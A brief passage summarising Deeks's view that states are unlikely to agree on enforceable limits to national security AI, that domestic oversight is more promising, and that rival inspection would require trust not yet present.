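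Deeks doubts that states will agree on limits to national security AI, because such limits are hard to enforce, and she expects more from domestic oversight. Inspection by rivals would make enforcement easier, but states would have to accept it before they had much reason to trust one another.
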